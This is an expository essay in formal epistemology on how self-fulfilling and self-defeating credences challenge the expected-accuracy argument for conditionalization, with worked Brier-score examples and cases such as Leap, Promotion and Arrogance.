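# Self-fulfilling credences and the evaluation of update rules

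## Credences, conditionalization and the accuracy argument for it

A credence, or degree of belief, is self-fulfilling when a higher credence in a proposition makes that proposition more likely to be true. The usual example is a jumper who is more likely to clear a gap the more confident she is that she will. Such cases matter in formal epistemology, which studies rational belief with mathematical tools, because they pose a problem for one of its central rules, conditionalization. This rule specifies how a person's credences should change in response to new evidence. A prominent argument for it appeals to accuracy: someone who plans to conditionalize can expect to end up with credences closer to the truth than someone who plans to do anything else. The argument is good, but it assumes that believing something has no effect on whether it is true. Philosophers disagree about whether to give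 up conditionalization, the argument, or neither when that assumption fails.

### Credences and how they change

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, measured from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). Someone who is 70 per cent sure they switched off the gas has a credence of 0.7 that they did. A person's credence function lists their credences in every proposition they have a view on. It is a probability function if it gives 1 to logical truths and 0 to contradictions, and if its value for "A or B" is the sum of its values for A and for B whenever A and B can't both be true. If someone is 0.7 sure of rain tomorrow and 0.6 sure of no rain, their credence function is not a probability function, because the two credences add up to 1.3 instead of 1.

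Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, gives an example of learning in which a parent is choosing a pet for her son from a green lizard, a red salamander and a spotted salamander. Suppose a friend starts with credence 0.5 that the family will get the lizard, 0.3 that it will get the red salamander and 0.2 that it will get the spotted one, and then hears that the pet is a salamander. The friend's credence in the lizard drops to 0. The news gives the friend no new reason to favour one salamander over the other, so the friend keeps the other two credences in their old ratio of three to two and scales them up until they sum to 1. The credence in the red salamander becomes 0.6 and the credence in the spotted one becomes 0.4.

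That is conditionalization. Write c for the old credence function, E for what the person learns and H for any proposition at all. The new credence in H is then the old credence in H given E:

new credence in H = c(H | E) = c(H & E) / c(E)

For the red salamander this is 0.3 divided by 0.5.

An update rule assigns a new set of credences to each thing one might learn, including things one doesn't end up learning. Had the friend heard "lizard", conditionalization would have put credence 1 on the pet's being green. Other rules are possible. One splits credence evenly among the remaining possibilities, which would give the two salamanders 0.5 each. Another makes the friend certain of whichever possibility is most likely. Horowitz points out that conditionalization fits the question people naturally ask themselves, which here is how likely the pet is to be red given that it's a salamander. This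 is a reason to like the rule, but hardly a proof. In *Justifying conditionalization*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) thought that none of the several existing defences directly addressed whether a person who conditionalizes can reasonably expect good results as far as belief is concerned.

### The Brier penalty and why it is strictly proper

Accuracy is closeness to the truth, which can be measured in more than one way. The Brier penalty, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared distance between a credence and the truth value of the proposition, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. The penalty for credence x in H is therefore (1 − x)² if H is true and x² if H is false, and a lower penalty means greater accuracy. The friend with credence 0.6 that the pet is a red salamander gets a penalty of 0.16 if the pet is red and 0.36 if it is spotted. The penalty for a whole credence function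 is the sum of the penalties for all its propositions.

Nobody knows the actual penalty before the truth is out, but anyone with credences can work out an expected one. If a person's credence in H is p, the expected penalty of a credence x is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²
= (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on x, and (x − p)² is zero when x equals p and positive otherwise. So p is the only credence that minimizes the expected penalty calculated with p. A measure with this feature is a strictly proper scoring rule. Likewise, an entire probability function has a lower expected penalty than any other when its own probabilities are used to calculate the expectation.

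Some reasonable-looking measures fail this test. Plain distance, without squaring, gives credence x an inaccuracy of 1 − x if H is true and x if H is false. Someone who is 0.8 sure of H would expect an inaccuracy of 0.32 from a credence of 0.8 but only 0.20 from a credence of 1. If they cared about plain distance, they would therefore have a reason to round their credences to 0 or 1 without any new evidence. Squaring removes this incentive because it penalizes large errors disproportionately.

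The philosopher James Joyce gave the best-known argument that a measure of accuracy should be strictly proper, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets it out. For any probability function, there is some body of evidence to which it is the only rational response, such as learning that the objective chances are exactly those numbers. But if the measure were not strictly proper, a person with some such function would expect another to be at least as accurate, and could rationally adopt it instead. Alan Hájek has criticised the argument and Richard Pettigrew has defended it. Ben Levinstein raised another worry. He argued that how much a proposition matters can depend on how the world turns out, and showed that measures which allow for this are not strictly proper.

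The accuracy argument needs the premise that the accuracy measure is strictly proper. Schoenfield (2017) explains in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy* that Greaves and Wallace stated their main result without this premise and got something weaker. Their result supports quasi-conditionalization, in which a person moves to whatever credences the conditionalized ones recommend. If accuracy were measured by plain distance, those would often be 0s and 1s. The conditionalized credences recommend themselves only with a strictly proper measure.

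### Greaves and Wallace's theorem

A person has a prior credence function c, which is a probability function. She knows that she will soon learn which one of the propositions E₁, …, Eₙ is true, and nothing more. These propositions form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true. Each proposition is called a cell and contains the fully specific states of the world in which it is true. In the pet case, "salamander" is a cell containing two states, red and spotted.

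Before the evidence arrives, she chooses an update rule R, which assigns one probability function to each cell. The argument fails without the restriction to one function per cell. Schultheis (2025), in *Accurate Updating*, describes the omniscient rule, which assigns credence 1 to all truths and only to them. Its penalty is zero in every state, so everybody expects it to have a lower penalty than conditionalization. But a friend who has heard only "salamander" cannot be certain of red in the red state and of spotted in the spotted one. So Greaves and Wallace compare only available rules, those that give the same credences in any two states where the evidence is the same.

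To score a rule at a state, one takes the credences that the rule assigns to the cell containing that state and works out their penalty there. The expected penalty of the rule is the average of these scores over all states, and the weights in the average are the person's present credences:

expected penalty of R = the sum, over all states s, of c(s) × (penalty at s of the credences R assigns to the cell containing s)

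Greaves and Wallace proved that, given a strictly proper measure, conditionalization has a lower expected penalty than every other available rule. (Cells to which the person gives credence 0 are an exception, since conditionalization is undefined there and they contribute nothing to the average.)

Their proof is nearly the same as one Peter Brown gave in 1976, and Pettigrew (2012) sets the two side by side in *Bayesian epistemology III*. Brown showed that someone who will later have to act on her credences expects to do at least as well by conditionalizing as by following any other rule. The proofs differ in that Brown's allows ties, because two sets of credences may lead to the same action, while strict propriety rules ties out in the accuracy proof.

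The proof goes one cell at a time. The credences that R assigns to a cell affect the penalty only at states inside that cell, so the whole sum splits into separate contributions, one for each cell. Take any cell E. Its contribution is

the sum, over the states s in E, of c(s) × (penalty of R(E) at s)

For a state inside E, c(s) is equal to c(E) × c(s | E). The factor c(E) is the same for every state in the cell and comes out in front:

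c(E) × the sum, over the states s in E, of c(s | E) × (penalty of R(E) at s)

The factor after c(E) is the expected penalty of R(E), calculated with the probability function c(· | E), the old credences conditional on E. By strict propriety, c(· | E) itself has a lower expected penalty on this calculation than any other function. Multiplying by the fixed positive number c(E) doesn't change which function is best, so the best choice for the cell is to conditionalize. The same reasoning covers each of the other cells. Conditionalization therefore has the lowest total, and a rule that departs from it in even one cell of positive credence has a strictly higher total.

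### A worked example

Suppose a person gives rain tomorrow a credence of 0.5. Tonight she will check a barometer, which she thinks equally likely to be falling or rising. Her credence in rain given a falling barometer is 0.8, and given a rising one it is 0.2. She looks, and it is falling. Here are three credences in rain that a rule might assign to that reading, with what each would cost her:

| Credence in rain | Penalty if it rains (weight 0.8) | Penalty if it stays dry (weight 0.2) | Expected penalty |
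|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (conditionalize) | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 (stay put) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 (jump to certainty) | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

Certainty does better than a credence of 0.8 on four such evenings out of five, but only by 0.04 each time. On the fifth evening it does worse by 0.36, which is more than the total gain of 0.16 on the other four. Leaving the credence unchanged is the worst of the three options because it ignores the barometer.

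The figures for a rising barometer mirror these. Over both readings, conditionalizing has an expected penalty of 0.16, never changing one's credence has 0.25, and always moving to the extreme that the reading favours has 0.20. Someone who conditionalized on a falling barometer and ignored a rising one would get the average of 0.16 and 0.25, which is 0.205. A clever response to one reading cannot make up for a poor response to the other.

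### How much the theorem establishes

The theorem concerns a choice that the person makes in advance. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018) note in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* that, given that one should minimize expected inaccuracy, the theorem shows that she should plan to conditionalize, but a further premise is needed to show that she should do so once the evidence is in. One candidate is Sarah Paul's principle that a planner should not abandon a plan unless something happens that she had not allowed for. This principle seems hard to deny in the barometer case, where she foresaw both readings.

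They also ask why the person's present credences should supply the weights in the average. Someone with a silly prior will find that conditionalizing on it looks best when that same prior supplies the weights, which gives her little reason to do it. Their own argument avoids this problem by not using expectations. They show that if a person's prior and her plan for updating don't fit together as conditionalization requires, some other pair of prior and plan has a lower total penalty in every state, so the choice of weights doesn't matter.

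Schoenfield identified a smaller gap in the proof. The proof treats a cell's being true and the person's learning that it is true as the same thing, but the two can differ.

### The pure observer

For self-fulfilling credences, the assumption that matters most is that the weight c(s) in the formula for expected penalty is the same whichever rule the person is considering. In the barometer example, rain has weight 0.8 in all three rows, whether she ends up with credence 0.8, 0.5 or 1. This is plainly right for weather, since a person's confidence doesn't affect whether it rains. Hilary Greaves uses the term "pure observer" for a believer whose credences can match the world well or badly but don't affect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the general condition act-state independence, a term from decision theory meaning that the option a person takes does not influence which state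 obtains. Dominance arguments need this condition too. Pettigrew and Briggs note that decision theorists agree on dominance at least where acts and states are independent, which leaves open what to say where they are not.

The proof uses the assumption when it applies strict propriety, which compares all candidate credences against a single, fixed probability function. If adopting a credence changed the chances, each candidate would need its own set of weights, and we could no longer infer that c(· | E) does best from the fact that it does best by its own weights. Even a small change in the chances can matter. If a credence of 0.8 left the chance of H at 0.8, but becoming certain of H raised its chance to 0.9, certainty would have an expected penalty of 0.10, against 0.16 for the credence given by conditionalization.

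## Ways in which an outcome can depend on a belief

The philosopher William James gave an early account of self-fulfilling belief in his 1896 lecture "The Will to Believe". The University of Notre Dame's *Take a Leap of Faith* presents the lecture as an answer to William Clifford, who thought it immoral to believe anything without sufficient evidence. James replied that some facts come about only if somebody believes in them first. The Daily Omnivore's *The Will to Believe* (2013) quotes one of his examples, friendship. Whether you come to like someone often depends on whether he assumes that you will and treats you with trust. If he stands aloof until he has proof, you will probably never like him.

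The jumper comes from *The Sentiment of Rationality*, another essay in the same book. James imagines that he is climbing in the Alps and can escape only by a terrible leap, of a kind he has never tried. If he is confident, his feet will be steady and he will get across, but if he is afraid, he will hesitate until he is exhausted, then jump badly and fall. So he will be right whether he believes he will succeed or believes he will fail. The only difference, James writes, is that "to believe is greatly to your advantage."

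James describes only two states of mind, confidence and doubt. A climber can also be 60 per cent sure of getting across, and to handle such cases we need to know how the chance of success varies with the climber's credence.

### The response function

A response function f gives the chance f(x) that a proposition is true if a person adopts credence x in it. For rain after a falling barometer, f(x) = 0.8 for every x. For James's climber, f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, and James doesn't specify the values in between.

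A fixed point is a credence x with f(x) = x, so adopting it makes the chance equal to x. In *Rational Feedback*, Reaber argues that a rational person who knows the response function and her own credence must be at a fixed point. If her credence in A is 0.9 and she knows that this credence makes the chance of A 0.6, she violates the Principal Principle, David Lewis's rule that a person who knows the chance of a proposition should have a credence equal to that chance.

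The argument can be put more exactly. Let P be her credence function at the moment when her credence takes effect, and let c be her credence in A. Then

c = P(A | my credence in A is c)
= P(A | the chance of A is f(c), and my credence in A is c)
= f(c)

The first line holds because she is certain what her credence is, so conditioning on it changes nothing. The second holds because she is certain of the response function, and the third holds by the Principal Principle. The derivation fails if she is unsure what her credence is or whether the moment has come.

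Hilary Greaves devised several of the standard examples. In one of them, Leap, Bob stands at the edge of a chasm, and if he jumps with credence x that he will get across, his chance of getting across is x. So f(x) = x and every credence is a fixed point. Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* uses a case with the same response function, Handstand, in which a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you will do one. A credence can also affect an outcome without affecting the believer's nerves or balance. In Reaber's King's Advisor, the king of Mars sets the chance of a prisoner's execution equal to his captive advisor's credence that it will happen.

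The credences in these cases are self-fulfilling, since f(x) increases with x. But a self-fulfilling credence doesn't have to match the chance it produces. Suppose confidence helps a jumper only somewhat, so that f(x) = 0.3 + 0.4x. Her chance of success is 0.7 if she is certain she will succeed and 0.3 if she is certain she will fail. Her credence equals her chance only at 0.5, the one fixed point of f.

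In Greaves's Promotion case, expecting an outcome makes it less likely. Alice's boss is insecure and prefers to promote people who don't expect it, and Alice can't hide what she expects. If her credence that she will get the promotion is x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x. Carr takes a similar example from the television comedy *Arrested Development*, in which an out-of-work actor auditions for the part of a frightened prison inmate. He is more likely to get the part if he thinks he won't, because then his fear will be real.

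A credence like Alice's is self-defeating, meaning that f(x) goes down as x goes up. There can be at most one fixed point, because a rising quantity and a falling one can be equal only once. For Alice it is 0.5, but she won't necessarily find it by correcting herself. If she starts at 0.9, she works out that her chance is 0.1 and moves there, which makes her chance 0.9 again, so she keeps alternating between the two. The same method would bring the jumper with f(x) = 0.3 + 0.4x closer to 0.5 at each step. Starting from 0.9, she would go to 0.66, then to about 0.56, then to about 0.53.

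In Pet 3, Horowitz changes the salamander example so that the choice of pet depends on what the friend believes. The parent likes the lizard, the red salamander and the spotted salamander about equally, but she likes her friend to be right and is uncannily good at making her choices match the friend's beliefs. The friend learns that the pet will be a salamander. The parent picks whichever salamander the friend believes she will pick, and flips a coin if the friend is neutral.

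Let x be the friend's credence in red. Horowitz doesn't say how high x must be to count as belief, but the fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1 whatever the threshold is. A friend who is certain of either colour will be right, and a friend with a credence of 0.5 will leave the choice to a coin. Any other credence differs from the chance of red that it produces. At 0.7, for example, the chance of red is either 0.5 or 1, depending on whether 0.7 counts as neutral or as belief.

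There may also be no fixed point. In Carr's Frustrating Handstand, the chance that you will do a handstand is 1 if your credence that you will is 0.5 or less, and 0 if it is higher, so no credence equals the chance it produces.

| Case | Response function | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| Rain after a falling barometer | f(x) = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Leap, Handstand, King's Advisor | f(x) = x | every credence |
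| Promotion | f(x) = 1 − x | 0.5 |
| Pet 3 | 0, 0.5 or 1, for belief in spotted, neutrality or belief in red | 0, 0.5 and 1 |
| Frustrating Handstand | 1 up to x = 0.5, then 0 | none |

The overall probability of an outcome depends on both the response function and how likely the person is to adopt each credence. Marxen, in *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*, gives an everyday example called Painful Prep. Sony has to take a course on mathematical proofs, which will go smoothly if he does some unpleasant preparation and badly if he doesn't. If he becomes highly confident that it will go badly, he won't be able to make himself prepare. From his record in such situations, he knows there is a 50 per cent chance that he will become this pessimistic. The chance that the course goes badly is close to 1 if he does and close to 0 if he doesn't, so overall it is about 0.5.

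Marxen concludes that 0.5 is the rational credence for Sony, and points out that Leap and Handstand are different. In those cases, Bob has no track record that shows which credence he will end up with, so he cannot take an average.

### When there must be a fixed point

Frustrating Handstand has no fixed point because its response function jumps. If f is continuous, meaning that its graph has no breaks, there is always at least one. To see why, subtract the credence from the chance:

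g(x) = f(x) − x

At x = 0, the difference g(x) = f(x) − x equals f(0), which can't be negative because no chance is below 0. At x = 1 it equals f(1) − 1, which can't be positive because no chance is above 1. Wherever g(x) = 0, f(x) = x, so if g is zero at either end, that end is a fixed point. Otherwise g is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Since g is continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that it is zero somewhere in between, which gives a fixed point there.

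Reaber traces the idea to Herbert Simon, who argued in 1954 that a forecaster can normally publish an election prediction that will remain correct after the public reacts to it. The result also holds for any finite number of propositions at once, provided the chances vary continuously with all the credences together. The proof for more than one proposition needs Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which extends the one-dimensional argument to any finite number of dimensions.

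The proof depends on the scale having two ends, as a puzzle involving beliefs about numbers shows. *Do Self-Fulfilling Beliefs Refute Evidentialism?* (2017), a Harvard University course handout, describes a game that the philosopher Andrew Reisner invented. Alice has to predict which number a mind-reading computer will display. If she believes it will be n, the computer displays n/2 + 1 when n is zero or above and n/2 − 1 when n is negative. If she doesn't have exactly one such belief, it displays 16. Only two predictions come true, 2 and −2. In a variant, the computer always displays n + 1, so no prediction comes true, even though n + 1 is a continuous function of n. The computer can always display a higher number than Alice predicts because numbers have no upper limit. It couldn't always do this with credences, which can't exceed 1.

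Continuity guarantees a fixed point, but a response function can have one without being continuous. The function in Pet 3 jumps and has three fixed points. A self-fulfilling case always has a fixed point, even if f jumps. The graph of f starts on or above the diagonal line where chance equals credence, and ends on or below it. To cross the line without touching it, the graph would have to jump downwards, but an increasing function can only jump upwards. So a case with no fixed point must include some range of credences where more confidence makes the outcome less likely.

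Reaber suggests that downward jumps may be rare in real life because people are bad at measuring each other's credences. A mind reader might intend to make A likely if your credence is at most 0.5 and unlikely if it is higher. But she can't reliably tell 0.499 from 0.501, so she will sometimes do the wrong thing when your credence is near 0.5. The chance of A then falls continuously as your credence rises, and at some point the two are equal. This is a good reason to expect continuity in practice, but as Reaber admits, it helps only a person who is sure that the mind reader is inexact.

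A fixed point can also be an odd credence to have. Carr imagines learning that the chance of H will be 0.79 if you adopt a credence of exactly 0.79 in H, and that otherwise the chance will be 0.5 higher or lower than whatever credence you adopt. By Reaber's argument, 0.79 is the only credence you could rationally have while knowing that you have it. Carr sees no reason to think that your evidence supports H to degree 0.79. I think these two claims are compatible.

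Reaber's argument shows that any credence other than 0.79 would look mistaken to you once you noticed you had it, but not that your initial information favoured 0.79.

### Causal, evidential and logical dependence

In Leap, Bob's credence affects the outcome causally, through his nerves and muscles. In Greaves's Arrogance, a man wonders whether he is arrogant. A high credence that he is arrogant is a sign that he isn't, since arrogant people seldom suspect it of themselves, but the credence has no effect on his character. If he took a pill that raised his credence from 0.2 to 0.9, he would be exactly as arrogant as before.

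"The chance if x is adopted" can be read in two ways. Suppose that only a tenth of the people who are 90 per cent sure of their own arrogance are in fact arrogant. If f(0.9) is the probability that the man is arrogant given the news that he has a credence of 0.9, then f(0.9) is 0.1. If f(0.9) is instead the chance that he would be arrogant were he to adopt that credence, then adopting it leaves the chance unchanged, and the response function is flat. In Leap both readings give f(x) = x. Marxen draws the same distinction between two ways of calculating expected accuracy. The causal version uses the probability that each state of the world would have if the person were to adopt the credence, and the evidential version uses the probability of each state given that the person does adopt it.

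Reaber discusses a purer case of evidential dependence, modelled on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory about a predictor who has already acted on a forecast of your choice. In Reaber's case, a perfectly reliable predictor has forecast your credence in A and set the chance of A accordingly. A may even be about the past, which your credence can't affect. Reaber thinks you should still be at a fixed point. This seems right, because the derivation from the Principal Principle requires only that you know what the chance is given your credence, not that your credence caused the chance.

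A credence can also settle the truth of a proposition by logic alone. The proposition "my credence in this proposition is above 0.5" is true if your credence in it is 0.7 and false if your credence is 0.3. No further event has to link the credence to the truth of the proposition, unlike when Bob jumps, and nothing is left to chance. So f(x) can only be 0 or 1, and the only possible fixed points are 0 and 1. This proposition has both. Replacing "above 0.5" with "at most 0.5" gives the response function of Frustrating Handstand, which has neither. Propositions about one's credences in other matters work similarly. For example, a person's credence in rain determines whether her beliefs about that credence are true.

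Some examples don't fit under just one of these headings. Carr mentions a trendsetter whose believing that something is cool can make it cool. The belief constitutes the coolness more than it causes it. Beliefs about one's own future actions are harder to place. People usually believe that they will do what they intend to do, and some philosophers hold that intending to do something requires believing that one will do it. A person's credence that she will go for a run tomorrow is therefore at least evidence that she will, and whether it also helps cause her to go depends on what intentions are.

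### Making a belief true and rewarding it

A mechanism that responds to a person's belief might make that belief true, but it might instead make some of her other beliefs more accurate, or pay her. In a case of Greaves's, a person can get five accurate credences about children in a nearby house by denying that there is a child in front of her.

Suppose somebody has tossed a fair coin and hidden the result, and a billionaire offers you a million dollars to become certain that it landed heads. The offer has no effect on the coin, so f(x) is 0.5 whatever you believe. With or without the prize, certainty has an expected Brier penalty of 0.5, and a credence of 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.25. The money gives you a practical reason to want to be certain, and perhaps to take a pill that would make you certain, but no reason to think that the coin landed heads.

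Marxen points out in *On the Epistemic Rationality and Significance of Self-Fulfilling Beliefs* that practical rationality depends on a person's preferences and epistemic rationality doesn't. If you have no use for a million dollars, the offer gives you no reason to do anything, but your evidence about the coin is the same as if you wanted the money.

Threats work the same way as prizes. Reaber imagines a mind reader who vows to kill you if your credence in A gets close to 0 or 1, and who then offers to tell you whether A is true. Normally you have nothing to lose by accepting free information. Here you should refuse it if you value your life, even though it would make your credence more accurate.

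It is harder to say what kind of reason you have when a belief would make itself true. James's climber has an excellent practical reason to be confident, since he will otherwise die. Carr notes that Handstand has a similar complication, because most people would like to be able to do a handstand, which can make certainty of success seem more reasonable than it is. It is controversial whether the climber also has an epistemic reason. Marxen quotes James Joyce, who holds that wishful thinking can be legitimate when a belief helps to make itself true. Carr disagrees, arguing that a rational believer tries to make beliefs match the world rather than changing the world to match them.

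Cases in which the self-fulfilling belief is unwelcome help us judge this dispute fairly. In Marxen's toothbrush example, you have good evidence that you will use your toothbrush again, but if you became convinced that you never would, you would throw it away and turn out to be right. Hardly anyone would call this a good reason to be convinced. Painful Prep is similar, but the stakes are higher. If Sony became certain that his course would go badly, he would very probably be right, and he would have a miserable term.

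## What expected accuracy recommends when belief affects truth

If Sony became certain that his course would go badly, he could expect to be right. Whether that counts in favour of the belief depends on how he calculates expected accuracy. There is only one way to calculate it for beliefs that don't affect the facts, such as beliefs about tomorrow's rain, but there are three for self-fulfilling and self-defeating credences. These three calculations often recommend different credences.

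### Three formulas

Carr presents the three formulas together in terms of accuracy. The versions below use the Brier penalty instead, so lower scores are better. Let c be a person's present credence function and q a credence the person might adopt in a proposition H.

| Version | Expected penalty of q |
|---|---|
| Act-insensitive | the sum, over all states s, of c(s) × (penalty of q at s) |
| Evidential | the sum, over all states s, of c(s given that she adopts q) × (penalty of q at s) |
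| Causal | the sum, over all hypotheses k about what each credence would bring about, of c(k) × (penalty q would get if k is true) |

The accuracy argument for conditionalization uses the act-insensitive formula, in which the weights are the same whichever credence the person is considering. Carr calls rules of this kind nonconsequentialist because they leave out the effects of adopting a credence.

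With the evidential formula, she instead weights each state by its probability given that she has adopted q. Each credence therefore gets its own weights, whether it affects H or is only evidence about whether H is true.

The causal formula ignores what adopting a credence would merely indicate about the truth. It uses what David Lewis called dependency hypotheses, each of which specifies what would be true if she adopted a given credence. One such hypothesis about a jumper is that he would get across if he were certain of it and would fall if he had any doubt. To evaluate q, she works out the penalty she would incur under each hypothesis if she adopted q, and weights it by her credence in that hypothesis. The evidential and causal formulas are both act-sensitive, or consequentialist in Carr's terms.

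Unvarying weights can give absurd advice about ordinary actions. In *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, Konek and Levinstein (2017) imagine someone deciding each evening whether to turn on the oven. He will either eat heartily that night or go hungry. In both states he would rather not pay for gas, so if the states have the same weights whatever he does, he should leave the oven off. This is bad advice because he is much more likely to eat if he cooks. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose decision theory uses unvarying weights, restricted the theory to cases in which the probabilities of the states don't depend on the act. Konek and Levinstein call this restriction Ind and note that early work on expected accuracy took it for granted.

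In their view, the act-insensitive formula is still the right way to judge a state of mind when Ind fails, because a state of mind is good if it fits the world as it is. They use the causal formula to judge the act of getting into that state, which is good if it has good effects.

The weights in the causal formula don't vary with q either, but they attach to hypotheses about what would happen, whereas the act-insensitive weights attach to what does happen. Greaves objected that the advice of a rule with unvarying weights therefore depends on how one divides up the possibilities. For a jumper, dividing them into success and failure gives a different answer from dividing them into dependency hypotheses. Konek and Levinstein reply that the right division is into states specific enough to settle every proposition the person has a credence in, because less specific states don't determine her overall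 accuracy.

The act-sensitive formulas become much simpler when the person knows the response function f and her credence really does affect H. Both then use f(q) as the probability of H when judging q:

expected penalty of q = f(q)(1 − q)² + (1 − f(q))q²
= (q − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q))

The term (q − f(q))² is the squared distance between the credence and the chance it produces, so it is zero at a fixed point. The term f(q)(1 − f(q)) measures how unpredictable the outcome is, from zero when the chance is 0 or 1 to 0.25 when the chance is 0.5. Beliefs about the weather don't affect how predictable it is, so the best credence is the one that matches the chance. But if belief affects truth, a credence can also improve expected accuracy by making the outcome easier to predict.

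### Leap and Promotion

In Leap, Bob's chance of clearing the chasm equals his credence that he will. The expected penalty of a credence q is

q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q²
= q(1 − q) × [(1 − q) + q]
= q(1 − q)

The expected Brier penalty is 0 at q = 0 and q = 1, 0.09 at 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.25 at 0.5. Both act-sensitive formulas therefore favour certainty of success and certainty of failure equally, and rank a credence of 0.5 last. Every credence in Leap matches the chance it produces, so the extreme credences win only because they make the outcome certain. Bob presumably strongly prefers getting across to falling into the chasm, but the Brier penalty is zero whichever outcome he is certain of.

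Under the act-insensitive formula, Bob has no reason to change his credence. If his present credence is p, the expected penalty for adopting credence q is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest at q = p. With a credence of 0.7, he expects a penalty of 0.21 from staying at 0.7 and 0.30 from becoming certain that he will succeed. If he started at 0.2 instead, he would expect to do best by staying there. Konek and Levinstein make this point with a series of Bob doppelgängers, one for each credence, each of whom prefers his own credence to all the others.

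In Promotion, Alice's chance is 1 − q, so the act-sensitive penalty is

(1 − q)(1 − q)² + q × q²
= (1 − q)³ + q³
= 1 − 3q(1 − q)

The product q(1 − q) is greatest when q is 0.5, so the penalty has its minimum there, 0.25. The penalty rises to 1 if Alice is certain either way, because she is then guaranteed to be wrong. In this case, the most accurate credence is also the only fixed point.

The act-insensitive formula's recommendation for Alice is less clear. If she uses her own credence as the weight, the formula recommends keeping it, as it did for Bob, so at 0.9 it recommends 0.9. But if Alice knows that her credence is 0.9, she also knows that her chance of promotion is 0.1, and it would be odd to ignore this when estimating how accurate she is. For such cases, Konek and Levinstein propose Deference to Chance, the principle that a person whose credences disagree with the chances she knows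 about should use the chances to estimate the penalty of any credence.

For someone with credence x in Promotion, the weights are then 1 − x for being promoted and x for not being promoted, which makes 1 − x the best credence. If Alice's credence is 0.9, she expects a penalty of 0.73 for that credence and only 0.09 for a credence of 0.1. If she kept switching to the credence she expected to be best, she would alternate between the two, as she did when correcting herself. She prefers the credence she has only when it is 0.5.

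Both approaches therefore single out 0.5, but under different conditions. The act-sensitive formulas recommend that Alice adopt 0.5 whatever her initial credence, while the act-insensitive formula, even with Deference to Chance, recommends 0.5 only if that is already her credence.

### When confidence has a weaker effect

In both Leap and Promotion, credence controls the chance completely. To see what happens with weaker effects, take the response function

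f(q) = (1 − b)/2 + bq

where b is the strength of the influence, from −1 to 1. Setting b = 1 gives Leap, b = −1 gives Promotion and b = 0 gives a fair coin. The jumper whom confidence helps only somewhat, with f(q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, has b = 0.4. Putting this function into the act-sensitive formula gives

expected penalty of q = (1 − b)/2 + (2b − 1) × q(1 − q)

| Case | q = 0 or 1 | q = 0.25 or 0.75 | q = 0.5 |
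|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion (b = −1) | 1 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Fair coin (b = 0) | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Modest help (b = 0.4) | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| b = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Strong help (b = 0.8) | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Leap (b = 1) | 0 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Under the act-sensitive formulas, the best credence changes abruptly when b passes 0.5. When b is below 0.5, the best credence is 0.5, even though more confidence would still make the outcome more predictable. When b is above 0.5, the best credence is 0 or 1. When b equals 0.5, all credences have the same expected accuracy, because any gain in predictability exactly offsets the loss from mismatching the chance.

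The case with b = 0.8 shows, as Leap does not, that a credence can have better expected accuracy than the fixed point even if it doesn't match the chance of success. A jumper who is certain of success has a 0.9 chance of succeeding, so her credence is too high, and she can work this out if she knows the response function. But the mismatch adds only (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 to her expected inaccuracy, while the part due to the jump's unpredictability falls from 0.25 at the fixed point to 0.09. Her total is 0.10, down from 0.25.

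So the act-sensitive formulas can recommend a credence that violates the Principal Principle. Reaber's argument rules out this credence for anyone who knows what her own credence is. In Leap, every credence is a fixed point, so maximizing expected accuracy never conflicts with the Principal Principle. Greaves's case of the children in the nearby house involves the same kind of tradeoff on a larger scale.

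### Arrogance and unstable advice

The causal and evidential formulas agree in Leap and Promotion because the credence causes the outcome it is evidence for. They disagree in Arrogance, where being confident that one is arrogant is evidence of humility but doesn't cause it. In Greaves's version, the probability that the man is arrogant, given that he ends up with credence x that he is, equals 1 − x.

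Suppose his credence that he is arrogant is now 0.3. The causal formula uses only two hypotheses, that he is arrogant whatever he believes and that he isn't arrogant whatever he believes. Their weights are 0.3 and 0.7, so the causal formula gives the same result as the act-insensitive one and recommends keeping his credence at 0.3. The evidential formula gives the same figures as in Promotion and recommends 0.5.

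The trouble with the causal advice starts when he follows it. If he becomes sure that he will keep a credence of 0.3, he has learned something about himself. People who end up with that credence are arrogant with probability 0.7, so he should now be 0.7 confident that he is one of them. With a weight of 0.7 on arrogance, the causal formula recommends 0.7:

| Credence | Causal penalty at the start | Evidential penalty | Causal penalty once he expects to stay at 0.3 |
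|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

If he decides on 0.7, then as soon as he is sure that he will adopt it, his credence that he is arrogant drops back to 0.3, and the formula recommends 0.3 instead. The recommendation keeps changing because deciding on a credence gives him evidence that a different one would be more accurate.

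Causal decision theorists call this problem decision instability. In an example that Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in 1978, a man believes that Death has predicted which of two cities he will visit and is waiting for him there. If he decides on Damascus, he becomes confident that Death is there, so Aleppo looks safer, but if he then decides on Aleppo, Damascus looks safer for the same reason.

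Greaves borrows a repair from Brian Skyrms and Frank Arntzenius, who treat deliberation as a gradual process. A person starts with credences about what she will do. She becomes a little more confident that she will take the options that look best, adjusts her other credences accordingly, and evaluates the options again. The process stops at an equilibrium, where further deliberation would not change her mind. She should then apply the causal formula using her equilibrium credences, not the ones she started with.

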